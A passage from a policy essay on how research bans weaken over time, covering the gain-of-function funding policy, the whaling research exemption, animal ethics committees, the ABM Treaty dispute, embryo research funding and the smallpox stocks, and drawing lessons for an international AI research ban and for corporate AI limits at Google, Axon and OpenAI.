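The new policy bans federal funding for research with a biological agent if the research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes this as a shift from a mainly list-based model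 to a broader, risk-based one. Research that might produce one of the outcomes, but isn't expected to, goes to a single federal review body, which advises the funding agency on whether the ban applies.

The U.S. Government policy is in some ways a big improvement on the Framework. Researchers must state in writing whether each proposal is covered, and the review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers. If a laboratory wrongly answered no on four proposals, an audit at the full rate would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of them (1 − 0.75^4). The body must also name its members and report every year on its recommendations. Under these rules, a funding agency could not have kept a project from the reviewers simply by reading a phrase narrowly.

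But the wording has the weakness that GAO criticised in 2023. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Officials therefore have to distinguish a non-trivial likelihood, which leads to review, from a substantial risk, which leads to a ban. A footnote adds that they should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. A lenient official could use that footnote to let through most flu research, and a strict one could ignore it.

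This may be why even some supporters of tighter rules are unhappy. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

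The suspended projects partly support these complaints. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it seems an odd target for a policy about catastrophic accidents. 虎嗅网 also reports that officials stopped some antibody work that had no direct connection to pathogens. But in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes a ban that clearly covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also supports reviewing doubtful cases, because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

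It is too early to say who is right. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to create the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and it gave universities until January 2027 to set up their own committees. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review body exist. If the ban does cover too much research, pressure for exceptions will grow, and a badly drafted exception can leave a ban with no effect.

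### An exemption as wide as the ban

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, lets any member government give its citizens permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and the conditions, and whaling under the permit is exempt from the rest of the convention. Whalers must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so a research programme can lawfully sell the meat.

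This hardly mattered while commercial whaling was legal. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which administers the convention, voted for a moratorium on it from the 1985–86 season. In 1987 Japan stopped commercial whaling in the Antarctic and started a research programme there, which had killed more than 6,700 minke whales by 2005. Its successor, JARPA II, aimed to take about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

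The Commission's Scientific Committee had plenty of expertise but no power to refuse permits. Governments had to send it their proposed permits before issuing them, and it could only comment. Its members often disagreed about the Japanese programmes, and its reports set out both positions. The Commission passed resolutions urging Japan to stop, but those weren't binding either.

The problem was visible without an audit, because Japan reported its catches, shops sold the meat, and critics objected from the beginning. Even so, 27 years passed before anyone with authority ruled on the question, in a case Australia brought against Japan at the International Court of Justice in 2010. Very few people were fooled and the boundary still stayed as it was, which shows that exposing a paper boundary doesn't help much if nobody has the power to change it. This makes the case a partial exception to the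 third premise.

The moratorium did have some effect on Japan. In its last commercial season in the Antarctic, Japan took around 1,900 minke whales, and its research programmes took far fewer every season. In law, the exemption covered everything the ban did, but Japan used only part of it, perhaps because a larger hunt would have been harder to defend as science.

The court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 in March 2014. Japan had argued that a government was entitled to decide for itself what research required. The judges accepted that governments have some discretion, but held that a permit isn't for scientific research merely because the government issuing it thinks so. They asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific objectives, and avoided ruling on Japan's motives.

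The court ruled against JARPA II because the programme's research aims did not justify the killing. It accepted that the programme involved science and found that selling the meat did not by itself make it unlawful.

- Japan had not seriously examined whether it could get some of the data without killing whales.
- It had roughly doubled the minke target from the earlier programme without adequately explaining why.
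- By its own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to answer some of the programme's questions.
- It caught only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, but did not change its objectives.
- After killing about 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which drew on nine of those whales between them.

Japan justified the size of the minke sample partly by its plan to study how several species compete. But it carried on with almost no data on the other species, so it probably didn't need 850 minke whales a year for that purpose.

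This reasoning could be useful for AI, because any ban on capabilities research will probably need an exemption for safety research. A company might say that it was training a large model in order to study deception. Inspectors couldn't verify that motive directly, but they could ask why a smaller model wouldn't do, how many training runs the experiment needed, and what the company had published from the last one. If the company trained 40 models for a study that needed four, the exemption would not cover the other 36. The court answered such questions only after the whales had been killed, but a restriction body would have to be able to ask them before training started.

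Japan obeyed the judgment and cancelled its hunt for the next Antarctic season, but then proposed a new research programme that would take 333 minke whales a year for 12 years. An expert panel of the Commission found that the proposal had not shown a need to kill whales, and the Scientific Committee was again divided. In October 2015 Japan withdrew its consent for the court to hear disputes about living resources in the sea, and in December it went ahead with the programme.

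In December 2018, after the Commission rejected its proposal to resume commercial whaling, Japan announced that it would leave the convention. It left in June 2019, began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, and ended its Antarctic hunt. This was good for Antarctic whales, but it showed the Commission that a member may leave once an exemption becomes less useful. A departure like this would be a bigger problem for an international AI agreement, since a country that left could do a lot of damage with research inside its own borders.

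### Two committees and the same proposal

In 1985, after exposés of abuse in laboratories, Congress and the Public Health Service set up a system of animal care and use committees, as *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* recounts. Each institution's own committee reviews proposed experiments on vertebrates. These committees see much more research than the pathogen review does and, unlike the whaling scientists, can refuse it.

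Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether committees' decisions on protocols, researchers' written plans for experiments, were reliable. They randomly sampled 50 committees and collected the three protocols each had reviewed most recently, 150 in all. They then randomly assigned each protocol to another of the 50 committees for a second review. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, they also planned to have about 500 individual members rate proposals on qualities such as scientific merit.

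Plous and Herzog found that the two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Reviewers found serious faults in 61% of the protocols, judging them hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

Simple agreement rates can mislead. If two committees each approved 90% of proposals by drawing lots, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians therefore often use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed and divides the result by its maximum possible value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the two committees in this example would score 0 despite agreeing 82% of the time.

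One possible weakness of the experiment is that the second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because refusing had no consequences for them. A 2001 note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, printed next to *Report of the UK Animal Procedures Committee for 2000*, reports Plous and Herzog's view that this harshness explains only part of the result. That seems right, since committees that shared a standard but differed in strictness should still tend to object to the same proposals. If the original committees had approved nearly everything, there would be few refusals to compare, and the experiment could have missed a weak relationship. A local committee may also know things about a laboratory that are not in the protocol.

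Later research suggests that the problem wasn't isolated. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* (Milford, De Clercq and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies that used several methods and found deficits in how committees weigh harms against benefits. An unclear mandate may be part of the cause. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes a small American study in which committee members weren't sure what they were supposed to assess.

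This was the best hidden of the three paper boundaries. The experiment that exposed its fault came sixteen years after the system was created. An observer at a single committee would have seen members read proposals, ask questions and sometimes refuse approval, and might well have been impressed. The fault appeared only when two committees judged the same proposal, which they normally had no reason to do.

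A boundary can exist only on paper even if the committees guarding it refuse some projects, because random refusals don't keep dangerous projects out for long when applicants can try again. Suppose each committee independently refuses 40% of dangerous proposals. A determined applicant who could go to three committees would get approval from at least one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4^3). If the committees shared a standard and a project clearly failed it, applying to more of them wouldn't help.

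Something similar could happen in AI if several countries each had a body that interpreted the same ban. A company whose project was refused in one country could submit it in another. MIRI's draft would reduce this risk by giving one division the power to interpret the ban, although domestic agencies would still explain the rules to researchers and decide whom to punish. Even within a single division, two panels could interpret the word "dramatically" differently without realising it.

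### What an outsider could measure

An outsider with access to the right figures could look for each of these faults. No single figure would be enough, because each also has a harmless explanation.

| Measure | Worrying result | Harmless explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant work referred | Very little reaches the reviewers | Researchers have given up the restricted work | Independent experts classify a sample of projects that nobody referred |
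| Refusal rate | Reviewers approve almost everything | A clear rule deters bad applications | Experts examine the approved projects, and researchers say what they dropped |
| Agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance | Close to zero | The applications contained too little information | Reviewers repeat the exercise with fuller applications |
| What refused applicants did next | The same work continues elsewhere or under another name | The new project really is safer | Experts compare the methods of the old and new projects |

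The refusal rate is the easiest measure to find and to misread. Imagine two countries whose restriction bodies each receive 100 applications in a year and refuse two. In each country, 50 laboratories would like to do forbidden research. In the first, the rule is clear, so 48 drop the idea and the body refuses the two that apply. In the second, the rule is vague, so all 50 apply, and the body refuses two and approves 48.

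Both bodies refuse 2% of applications, but the first stopped all the forbidden research and the second stopped almost none. The first body's 98% approval rate is the result of a good rule, so critics would be wrong to hold it against the body. Examining the approved projects would reveal the difference, because all 98 are harmless in the first country and nearly half are forbidden in the second. An expert who checked ten of the second body's approvals at random would almost certainly find at least one that should have been refused.

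The four referrals under the HHS Framework are hard to interpret for the same reason. GAO describes how, when a proposal seemed to need the special review, an NIH committee let researchers go through with it, change or remove the part that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Each researcher who removed a dangerous experiment made the country slightly safer without adding to the number of referrals. That low number would be a sign of success if this happened 40 times, but a sign that the boundary existed only on paper if it never happened and officials were reading "reasonably anticipated" narrowly.

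The undefined wording and the bat coronavirus case make the second explanation look more likely, but a count of altered proposals would settle much of the argument. GAO found that HHS agencies already share some figures on their risk reviews with other parts of government, but not with the public. Officials at two of the agencies supported publishing how many projects they had reviewed and how many they had rejected because of the risks. This shouldn't be too difficult, since the programme that regulates select agents already publishes how many restricted experiments it approves and denies each year.

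A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a boundary is good either. The body could be refusing the wrong projects, as the animal committees may have done, or protecting established companies from competitors.

What refused applicants do next is more informative, but it takes longer to appear. One of the flu projects under the Framework went ahead with methods that avoided making an enhanced pathogen, a result a restriction body should want. Japan's new whaling programme was smaller than JARPA II, but the experts were still not convinced that it needed to kill whales. A refused AI company might move the work to a subsidiary abroad, split it into parts that each look harmless, or call it safety research. A year after each refusal, a restriction body could ask the applicant how it had used the staff and computing power, and compare the answer with what the company had published or released.

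## Unchanged words, changed meaning

A prohibition can stop blocking dangerous research even if nobody changes its wording. Officials can adopt a new reading of the same words, which Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion. They can also grant a temporary permission and renew it so often that it becomes permanent in practice. Officials reinterpreted the rules on American missile defence and embryo research, and they have repeatedly renewed permission to keep the world's last stocks of smallpox virus.

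### Missile defence and the word "develop"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each side could keep a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Article V banned both from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty did not restrict research, so the scope of the ban depended on where research ended and development began.

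Before the Senate approved the treaty, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told it that scientists could work on anything inside a laboratory, and that development began with field tests of a prototype or breadboard model (a rough working assembly of the parts). The negotiators chose this point partly because each country could observe the other's field tests by satellite but could not see inside its laboratories. An AI agreement that restricted large training runs but not small experiments would draw its line for a similar reason.

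In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which included research on orbiting lasers that might shoot down missiles. Under Smith's reading, the United States could study such a laser but not test one in space. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty also allowed testing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the Soviets said the programme would violate the treaty, Smith said the new reading would gut it, and many European members of NATO objected.

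Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based the broad reading on two passages.

- Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Sofaer thought this limited Article V to the technology of 1972, which did not include lasers.
- Agreed Statement D, which the negotiators attached to the treaty, covers future systems "based on other physical principles". If either side created one, the two would discuss limits on it. Sofaer argued that nobody would have needed this statement if Article V already banned such systems.

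Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" suggests a list of examples that could change, so the treaty covers a system because of its purpose. They also argued that Article V left both sides free to develop new kinds of defence at fixed sites on land, so the two countries needed Statement D to stop either from deploying one without agreement. The narrow reading makes better sense of the treaty as a whole, though Sofaer's wasn't absurd.

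The timing of the broad reading is harder to defend. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which supported that reading, explained that unexpectedly good results from some Star Wars experiments had made it urgent to establish exactly what the treaty barred. Nobody had found that missile defences were less dangerous than people thought in 1972. If the narrow reading was correct, the broad one was an attempt at drift as defined earlier.

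### The fight over the record

Sofaer also relied on the secret record of the negotiations, in which he believed the Soviets had refused to accept a ban on testing future technology. The administration wanted senators to accept this claim without seeing the record. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) credits Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and William Cohen, a Republican, with extracting the record over many months, helped by senior senators of both parties.

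Nunn, by then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published his rebuttal in March 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*, he accused Sofaer of omitting key testimony and drawing false inferences. He concluded that the Senate had understood "beyond a reasonable doubt" in 1972 that it was approving a ban on developing such weapons. Nunn also studied what the negotiators had intended and how both countries had behaved since. The Los Angeles Times commentary *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap* describes his evidence as copious and mostly clear.

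The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reports that when Sofaer replied in May, he conceded that some Nixon officials had implied the narrow reading before the Senate approved the treaty, but he still thought the text and negotiating history justified testing. His argument was reasonable, because a treaty binds governments to what they agreed with each other, whatever one of them told its own legislature. If the Soviets had never accepted Smith's line, the Senate's understanding would have restrained only the United States. But both countries had kept to the narrow reading for 15 years. The Soviets' obvious interest in calling Star Wars a violation in 1985 doesn't explain their behaviour before the program existed.

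### Why the narrow reading survived

Within weeks of McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz tried to calm the allies by promising that the United States would keep to the narrow reading, although he considered the broad one fully justified. This made the narrow reading a policy that the administration could drop at any time.

Congress made the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty harder to drop by attaching a condition to the defence budget at the end of 1987. The government could spend Star Wars money only on tests consistent with a plan it had sent to Congress that April, which followed the narrow reading. The dispute also threatened Reagan's next arms treaty, on intermediate-range missiles. Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing* covers a warning about this from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The Senate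 approved the missile treaty in 1988 on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and Senate understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993, and in 2002 the United States withdrew from that treaty openly, after giving notice.

Control over money probably mattered most, since nobody could test a space weapon without a budget from Congress. Nunn also had a specific answer from 1972 to hold Sofaer to. Most AI proposals have no comparable record. If MIRI recorded now whether a 20% saving in computation is "dramatic" under its agreement, a later official who disagreed would have to contradict that record openly. Control over funding would help much less with AI, because Congress can't defund research that a company pays for itself.

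The treaty had a joint commission where the two sides could discuss compliance, but it could not settle what the treaty meant because neither side could outvote the other. Internal legal review did not stop the change either, because the government's own legal adviser had proposed it.

The administration also gave up less than it might seem. According to an internal paper in the records of the State Department's Office of the Historian, the narrow reading was sufficient for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it in full. The paper also expressed doubt that the United States would gain by reading single sentences of the treaty in isolation while accusing the Soviets of violating it with a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The narrow reading might not have survived if it had blocked a weapon that was ready to test.

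### Cells from embryos that someone else destroyed

Since 1996, Congress has attached the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the health department's annual budget. The amendment forbids spending federal money on "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed". Privately funded research stayed legal, whereas British law regulates embryo research regardless of who funds it.

In November 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin announced that he had grown human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. Extracting the cells destroyed the embryos, so he had used private money. But the cells keep dividing in the laboratory for years, so other scientists could work with them without destroying more embryos. NIH's director asked the department's top lawyer, Harriet Rabb, whether federal money could pay for that work.

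Rabb (1999), in *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, concluded that the law allowed such funding. According to the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation, she reasoned that the law defines an embryo as an organism and that stem cells are not organisms. Congressman Jay Dickey objected that she was using a new definition that undermined the ban on funding embryo research. The Department of Health and Human Services answered that the definition came from the statute.

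Rabb seems right that a dish of cells isn't an embryo. It is harder to say whether the research includes extracting the cells. Critics thought it did, since the experiments could not happen without the extraction. On Rabb's reading, a laboratory could destroy an embryo with private money and then study its cells with public money. Public spending on the cells would also give people a reason to produce more of them. The amendment's sponsors are unlikely to have wanted this.

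Supporters could reply that the words "are destroyed" describe what happens in the project the government is funding. Congress wrote them before anyone had human embryonic stem cells, and it could have banned research that depends on the destruction of embryos. NIH (1999) added that federal involvement would bring more openness and oversight, which may be a good reason to fund the research but doesn't affect what the law means.

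The dispute reached the courts after President Obama widened funding in 2009. Two adult stem cell researchers sued, and in 2010 federal judge Royce Lamberth blocked the funding because he thought the law plainly covered the whole chain of work. An appeals court reversed him 2–1 in 2011. The majority found the wording ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, and noted that Congress had re-enacted the same words every year while knowing how the department read them. Lamberth then ruled for the government, the appeals court agreed in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

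The re-enactments are limited evidence that Congress accepted Rabb's reading. Opponents needed a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature to overrule her, so Congress could have left the words unchanged because it was deadlocked.

Rabb's reading looks more fair than evasive. She faced a question that nobody had been able to ask before, whereas Sofaer had to explain away an answer that officials had given the Senate in 1972. Rabb also answered before NIH spent anything, and according to HHS, NIH then withheld the money until it had written guidelines and set up oversight. Still, her reading left the sponsors with a much weaker ban than they probably thought they had.

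Courts now give American agencies less freedom to reinterpret the laws they administer. The 2011 ruling relied on a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. Unless Congress expressly left the choice to an AI agency, judges would decide for themselves what a word like "dramatically" meant.

Rabb's question could come up almost unchanged in AI. Suppose a law bans research in which someone trains a model above a certain size. A company abroad trains one, and a university wants to study it without training anything. The study could improve safety, but it could also teach people how to build the next such model. The drafters would do better to state in the law whether the ban covers such studies than to leave the question to a lawyer years later.

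### A virus with a date for its destruction

Smallpox killed about 30% of people who caught it until a campaign by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it in 1977. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since the 1980s only two sites, the CDC in Atlanta and a Russian institute, have had permission to keep the virus. In 1994 Russia moved its stock from Moscow to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, without WHO's approval, and WHO could do nothing about it.

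Most governments expected to destroy these stocks too. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, by the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker, traces the early deadlines. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, made every decision in the table except the one in 1990.

| Year | Decision | Date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee recommends destroying the virus | End of 1993 |
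| 1996 | The Assembly sets a later date | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | It authorises a temporary research programme | End of 2002 |
| 2002 | It extends the programme | None until the research is complete |
| 2007 | It asks for a major review of the research | None |
| 2011 | It reaffirms that the stocks should be destroyed | None |
| 2014 | It fails to agree on a date | None |
| 2024 | It endorses keeping the virus | None; review by 2029 |

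The committee confirmed its advice unanimously in 1994, after a review found that the risk of a release outweighed the benefits of keeping the stocks. Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011) reports that in 1996 the Assembly instead adopted a delay that the United States supported. A Soviet defector, Ken Alibek, had told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of the virus as a weapon, and American officials came to suspect that other countries had hidden samples.

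In 1999 the United States wanted a research programme with no end date. India insisted on an amendment that would stop all work with live virus at the end of 2002 unless the Assembly extended it. In May 2002, after the anthrax letters of the previous autumn, the Assembly extended the programme indefinitely but still called it temporary.

The 2002 extension changed the default to permission. Countries that wanted to destroy the virus now needed a new decision from an Assembly that usually acts by consensus, so the United States and Russia, which held all the authorised stocks, could block destruction by withholding their agreement.

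### Which research is essential

In 1999 the Assembly also created the WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the smallpox virus). WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) describes the committee's original task as establishing "what research, if any, must be carried out" before countries could agree on when to destroy the virus. The committee reviews every proposed experiment with live virus, and WHO's secretariat gives the final approval. Tucker adds that projects had to offer a direct benefit to public health.

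The Assembly later said it would allow "essential" research for public health, a term that is open to interpretation. If doctors already have three good tests for smallpox, a fourth that works faster in a remote clinic would be useful, but people could argue for years about whether it is essential. Third World Network, a campaign group that wants the virus destroyed, predicted that people who want to keep it would try hardest to create uncertainty over this word.

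In 2012 the campaign group People's Health Movement complained in its *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* that the programme was growing. It argued that the number of projects should have been falling towards zero, because the recent major review had found the research nearly complete. It gave sequencing the virus's DNA as an example of work that was undoubtedly finished. But a WHO presentation on the programme for 2020 to 2023 still included sequencing 40 samples in Atlanta and 50 in Siberia.

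There is a good argument for that sequencing, because a DNA record would preserve some of what scientists could learn from a sample after it was destroyed. But no one had promised to destroy the samples after sequencing them, which weakens the argument.

Renewal also happened project by project. According to WHO, all the live-virus proposals approved for 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing work. Reviewers can easily approve an extension because an earlier review accepted the project's purpose and the laboratory is already running.

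### The glowing virus

Rules from 1994 barred laboratories other than the two smallpox repositories from holding more than 20% of the virus's DNA, and barred scientists from inserting smallpox DNA into related viruses. In November 2004 the advisory committee recommended looser rules for genetic work. Miller reports in *7 recommendations on smallpox* that the committee wanted to let the two repositories add a gene to live smallpox virus to make it glow green, which would help test drugs. It also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments up to the 20% limit.

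Opponents thought genetically engineering smallpox with WHO's approval would set a dangerous precedent. After the Assembly met in May 2005, Tanne's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* reported only that scientists might be allowed to manipulate fragments. People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*, a critical account, claims that WHO's director-general reversed the committee's decision under pressure.

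The rule today is strict, whatever happened in 2005. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes recommendations, revised in 2016, that prohibit any genetic engineering of the virus and any attempt to make live virus from DNA. So outsiders could still resist a specific loosening, even while they kept losing the argument about the date. It is easier to explain a glowing smallpox virus to a health minister than another extension of a drug study.

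### Who sat on the committee

Tucker and Okutani's *Global Governance of "Contentious" Science*, a study of the committee's first five years, describes how WHO recruited a Swiss virologist to choose the members. He looked for the world's leading poxvirus experts and chose 16 voting members, with every WHO region represented, and ten advisers. At the first meeting, four veterans of the eradication campaign pressed for a firm date for destroying the virus, while others wanted more research because of the bioterrorism threat. They compromised on a research programme with a time limit. The United States paid for nearly all the live-virus research at both sites.

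Critics say the membership favoured keeping the virus. People's Health Movement points to a vote in 2013 on whether scientists still needed live virus to develop drugs. A bare majority said yes, and Americans cast four of the 15 votes. If the vote was 8 to 7 and all four Americans voted yes, the result without them would have been 4 to 7. But the critics' account doesn't include how the Americans voted.

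WHO had appointed a separate group of public health experts to review the same research, and in 2013 they found no remaining public health reason to keep the virus. The advisory committee largely agreed with them, except about drugs, and that one disagreement was enough to keep the stocks. Such close agreement between groups with different backgrounds counts against the idea that the specialists were simply protecting their field.

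Defence and biodefence laboratories remain well represented. As of April 2026, WHO's published list has a chairman from Britain's defence science laboratory and 16 other members, including a scientist from the German army's microbiology institute and a former director of the main American biodefence centre. WHO separately lists representatives of both repositories. People who have spent their careers preparing for a smallpox attack know a lot about the virus, but they may find it hard to say that the preparations are complete.

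The complaint that the committee is opaque seems less fair. Tucker and Okutani found that WHO posted project summaries and detailed minutes online, far more than its member states usually received. Outsiders had much more information about the committee than about the American pathogen review.

### Did each extension answer a medical need?

Defenders of the extensions have a good case for the early years, and the 1999 extension looks like a justified revision. Before that decision, the Institute of Medicine had listed what was missing: better diagnostic tests, a safer vaccine, and at least two antiviral drugs that worked in different ways. There was no licensed drug for smallpox, and after a terrorist attack the disease might spread faster than officials could vaccinate people. The evidence about Soviet weapons was also new.

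The anthrax letters gave governments a reason in 2002 to fear biological attacks and to allow more time. The letters did not justify removing the deadline altogether, because governments could have set a new date.

The research did produce results, including the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, which the US FDA approved in July 2018. That September, most of the committee's members thought vaccine development no longer needed live virus beyond the studies already approved. Members were divided about diagnostic tests, and a majority still wanted live virus for drug development, particularly for a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. The FDA approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021.

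By then scientists had largely delivered what the Institute of Medicine had asked for, but the virus stocks remained. The committee advised by consensus that WHO should keep the virus, and the Assembly endorsed this in 2024. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the purposes as smallpox preparedness and "mpox prevention and response". The latest committee meeting it lists was in November 2024, and the Assembly plans its next review for 2029 or sooner.

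Mpox, which is caused by a relative of the smallpox virus, was a serious new problem. WHO counted about 87,000 cases and 112 deaths in the outbreak that began in 2022, according to a later briefing from People's Health Movement. Many countries used smallpox vaccines and drugs against mpox, but this mostly shows that the earlier smallpox research was worthwhile. Scientists can study mpox with the mpox virus, and smallpox vaccines don't contain smallpox virus. In two large trials reported in 2024, the smallpox drug tecovirimat did not make mpox lesions heal faster than a placebo.

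Synthetic biology has also changed the argument. Researchers built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA and published the work in 2018. Someone with enough skill could probably make smallpox the same way, so destroying the two stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone. This strengthens the case for having drugs, but it weakens the argument for keeping the stocks in case scientists need them, since governments could recreate the virus in an emergency.

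D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign and wanted the virus destroyed, told Tucker and Okutani that the American government saw the review process as a way to keep its stocks indefinitely. He was hardly neutral, and a government that kept finding honest reasons for delay would have behaved much the same way. But after 2021 most of the old reasons no longer applied and new ones replaced them, which looks more like drift than revision. The change has done no known harm so far, and WHO, which inspects both sites every two years, has found them secure.

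Delay was always easy to defend because it seemed to carry little risk. A government that kept the virus could still decide to destroy it at the next review, but might regret destroying it now. If the chance of an escape were one in a thousand each year, a five-year extension would add a risk of only about 0.5%, which many people would accept for a useful drug. Over the 33 years since the first deadline, the same annual risk would add up to about 3%, but the Assembly never had to vote on whether to accept that total.

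A restriction body that gave an AI company a temporary licence for prohibited research would hear similar arguments at every renewal. The company would have staff and equipment in place, and it could always point to some benefit from another year. Refusing would at least be easier, because the body could grant a new licence later if refusing proved to be a mistake.

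## How limits on AI work have moved so far

The second premise is that most of the pressure on a restriction body will be to loosen its restrictions. No public body yet defines forbidden AI research, so the best evidence comes from limits that companies have set for themselves. A company writes its own limit, interprets it and loses money by keeping it, so it faces commercial pressure more directly than a public body would. It can also tighten a limit much faster than a legislature can.

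### Google's list

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, an American defence programme that used AI to identify military targets. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that included a list of "AI applications we will not pursue". Data Center Dynamics quotes the entries on technologies likely to cause overall harm, on weapons, and on surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms". EFF, a digital rights group, reports a fourth entry, on technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

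Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the replacement, a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". An employee assigned to a missile guidance system could previously point to a rule against it, but under the new wording could only ask whether the project had enough oversight.

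Google gave two reasons for removing the weapons language from its AI principles. Its post, which did not highlight the removal (Bicheno, 2025), said that the technology "has evolved rapidly" since 2018 and that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). Neither reason is evidence that AI weapons had become safer. Rapid change could just as easily justify more prohibitions, and the argument about democracies may be a good reason to compete with rivals, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the work is.

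*Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) calls Google's new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Fortune, 2025) notes that Google dropped the promise a few weeks after its chief executive attended Donald Trump's inauguration, which suggests a political motive but does not prove one.

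### Axon's ethics board

No outside body oversaw Google's list. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI Ethics Board of a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise, but Axon sometimes followed its advice. In 2019 the company agreed not to put facial recognition on its body cameras, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*.

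Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal to mount Tasers on drones, and in May 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. Later that month a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop the drone anyway and place it in schools, surrounded by cameras streaming live video, a use the board had never evaluated.

Nine of the 12 members of Axon's ethics board resigned four days later. Many on the board thought the company was "trading on the tragedy", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, who had argued that the drone could save lives, said the company was "pausing work on this project", according to Futurism.

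The resignations stopped work on the Taser drone, at least for a while, which the vote had not done, but members can use that leverage only once. The former members' report, Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, describes Axon as still pursuing the idea, and The Markup (2023) reports that the company later bought a military drone maker. The purchase suggests that losing the board had not ended Axon's interest in drones, though it doesn't show that the company resumed work on the Taser drone.

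Here, a disaster created pressure for fewer limits. People who have just seen a disaster want whatever might prevent the next one. If a foreign AI system disabled a power grid, many people would probably demand a stronger domestic system before a research ban.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The version of 15 April 2025 added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI attached four conditions:

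- It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause drew immediate criticism, according to Fortune (2025). So did another change in the same revision, which made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation.

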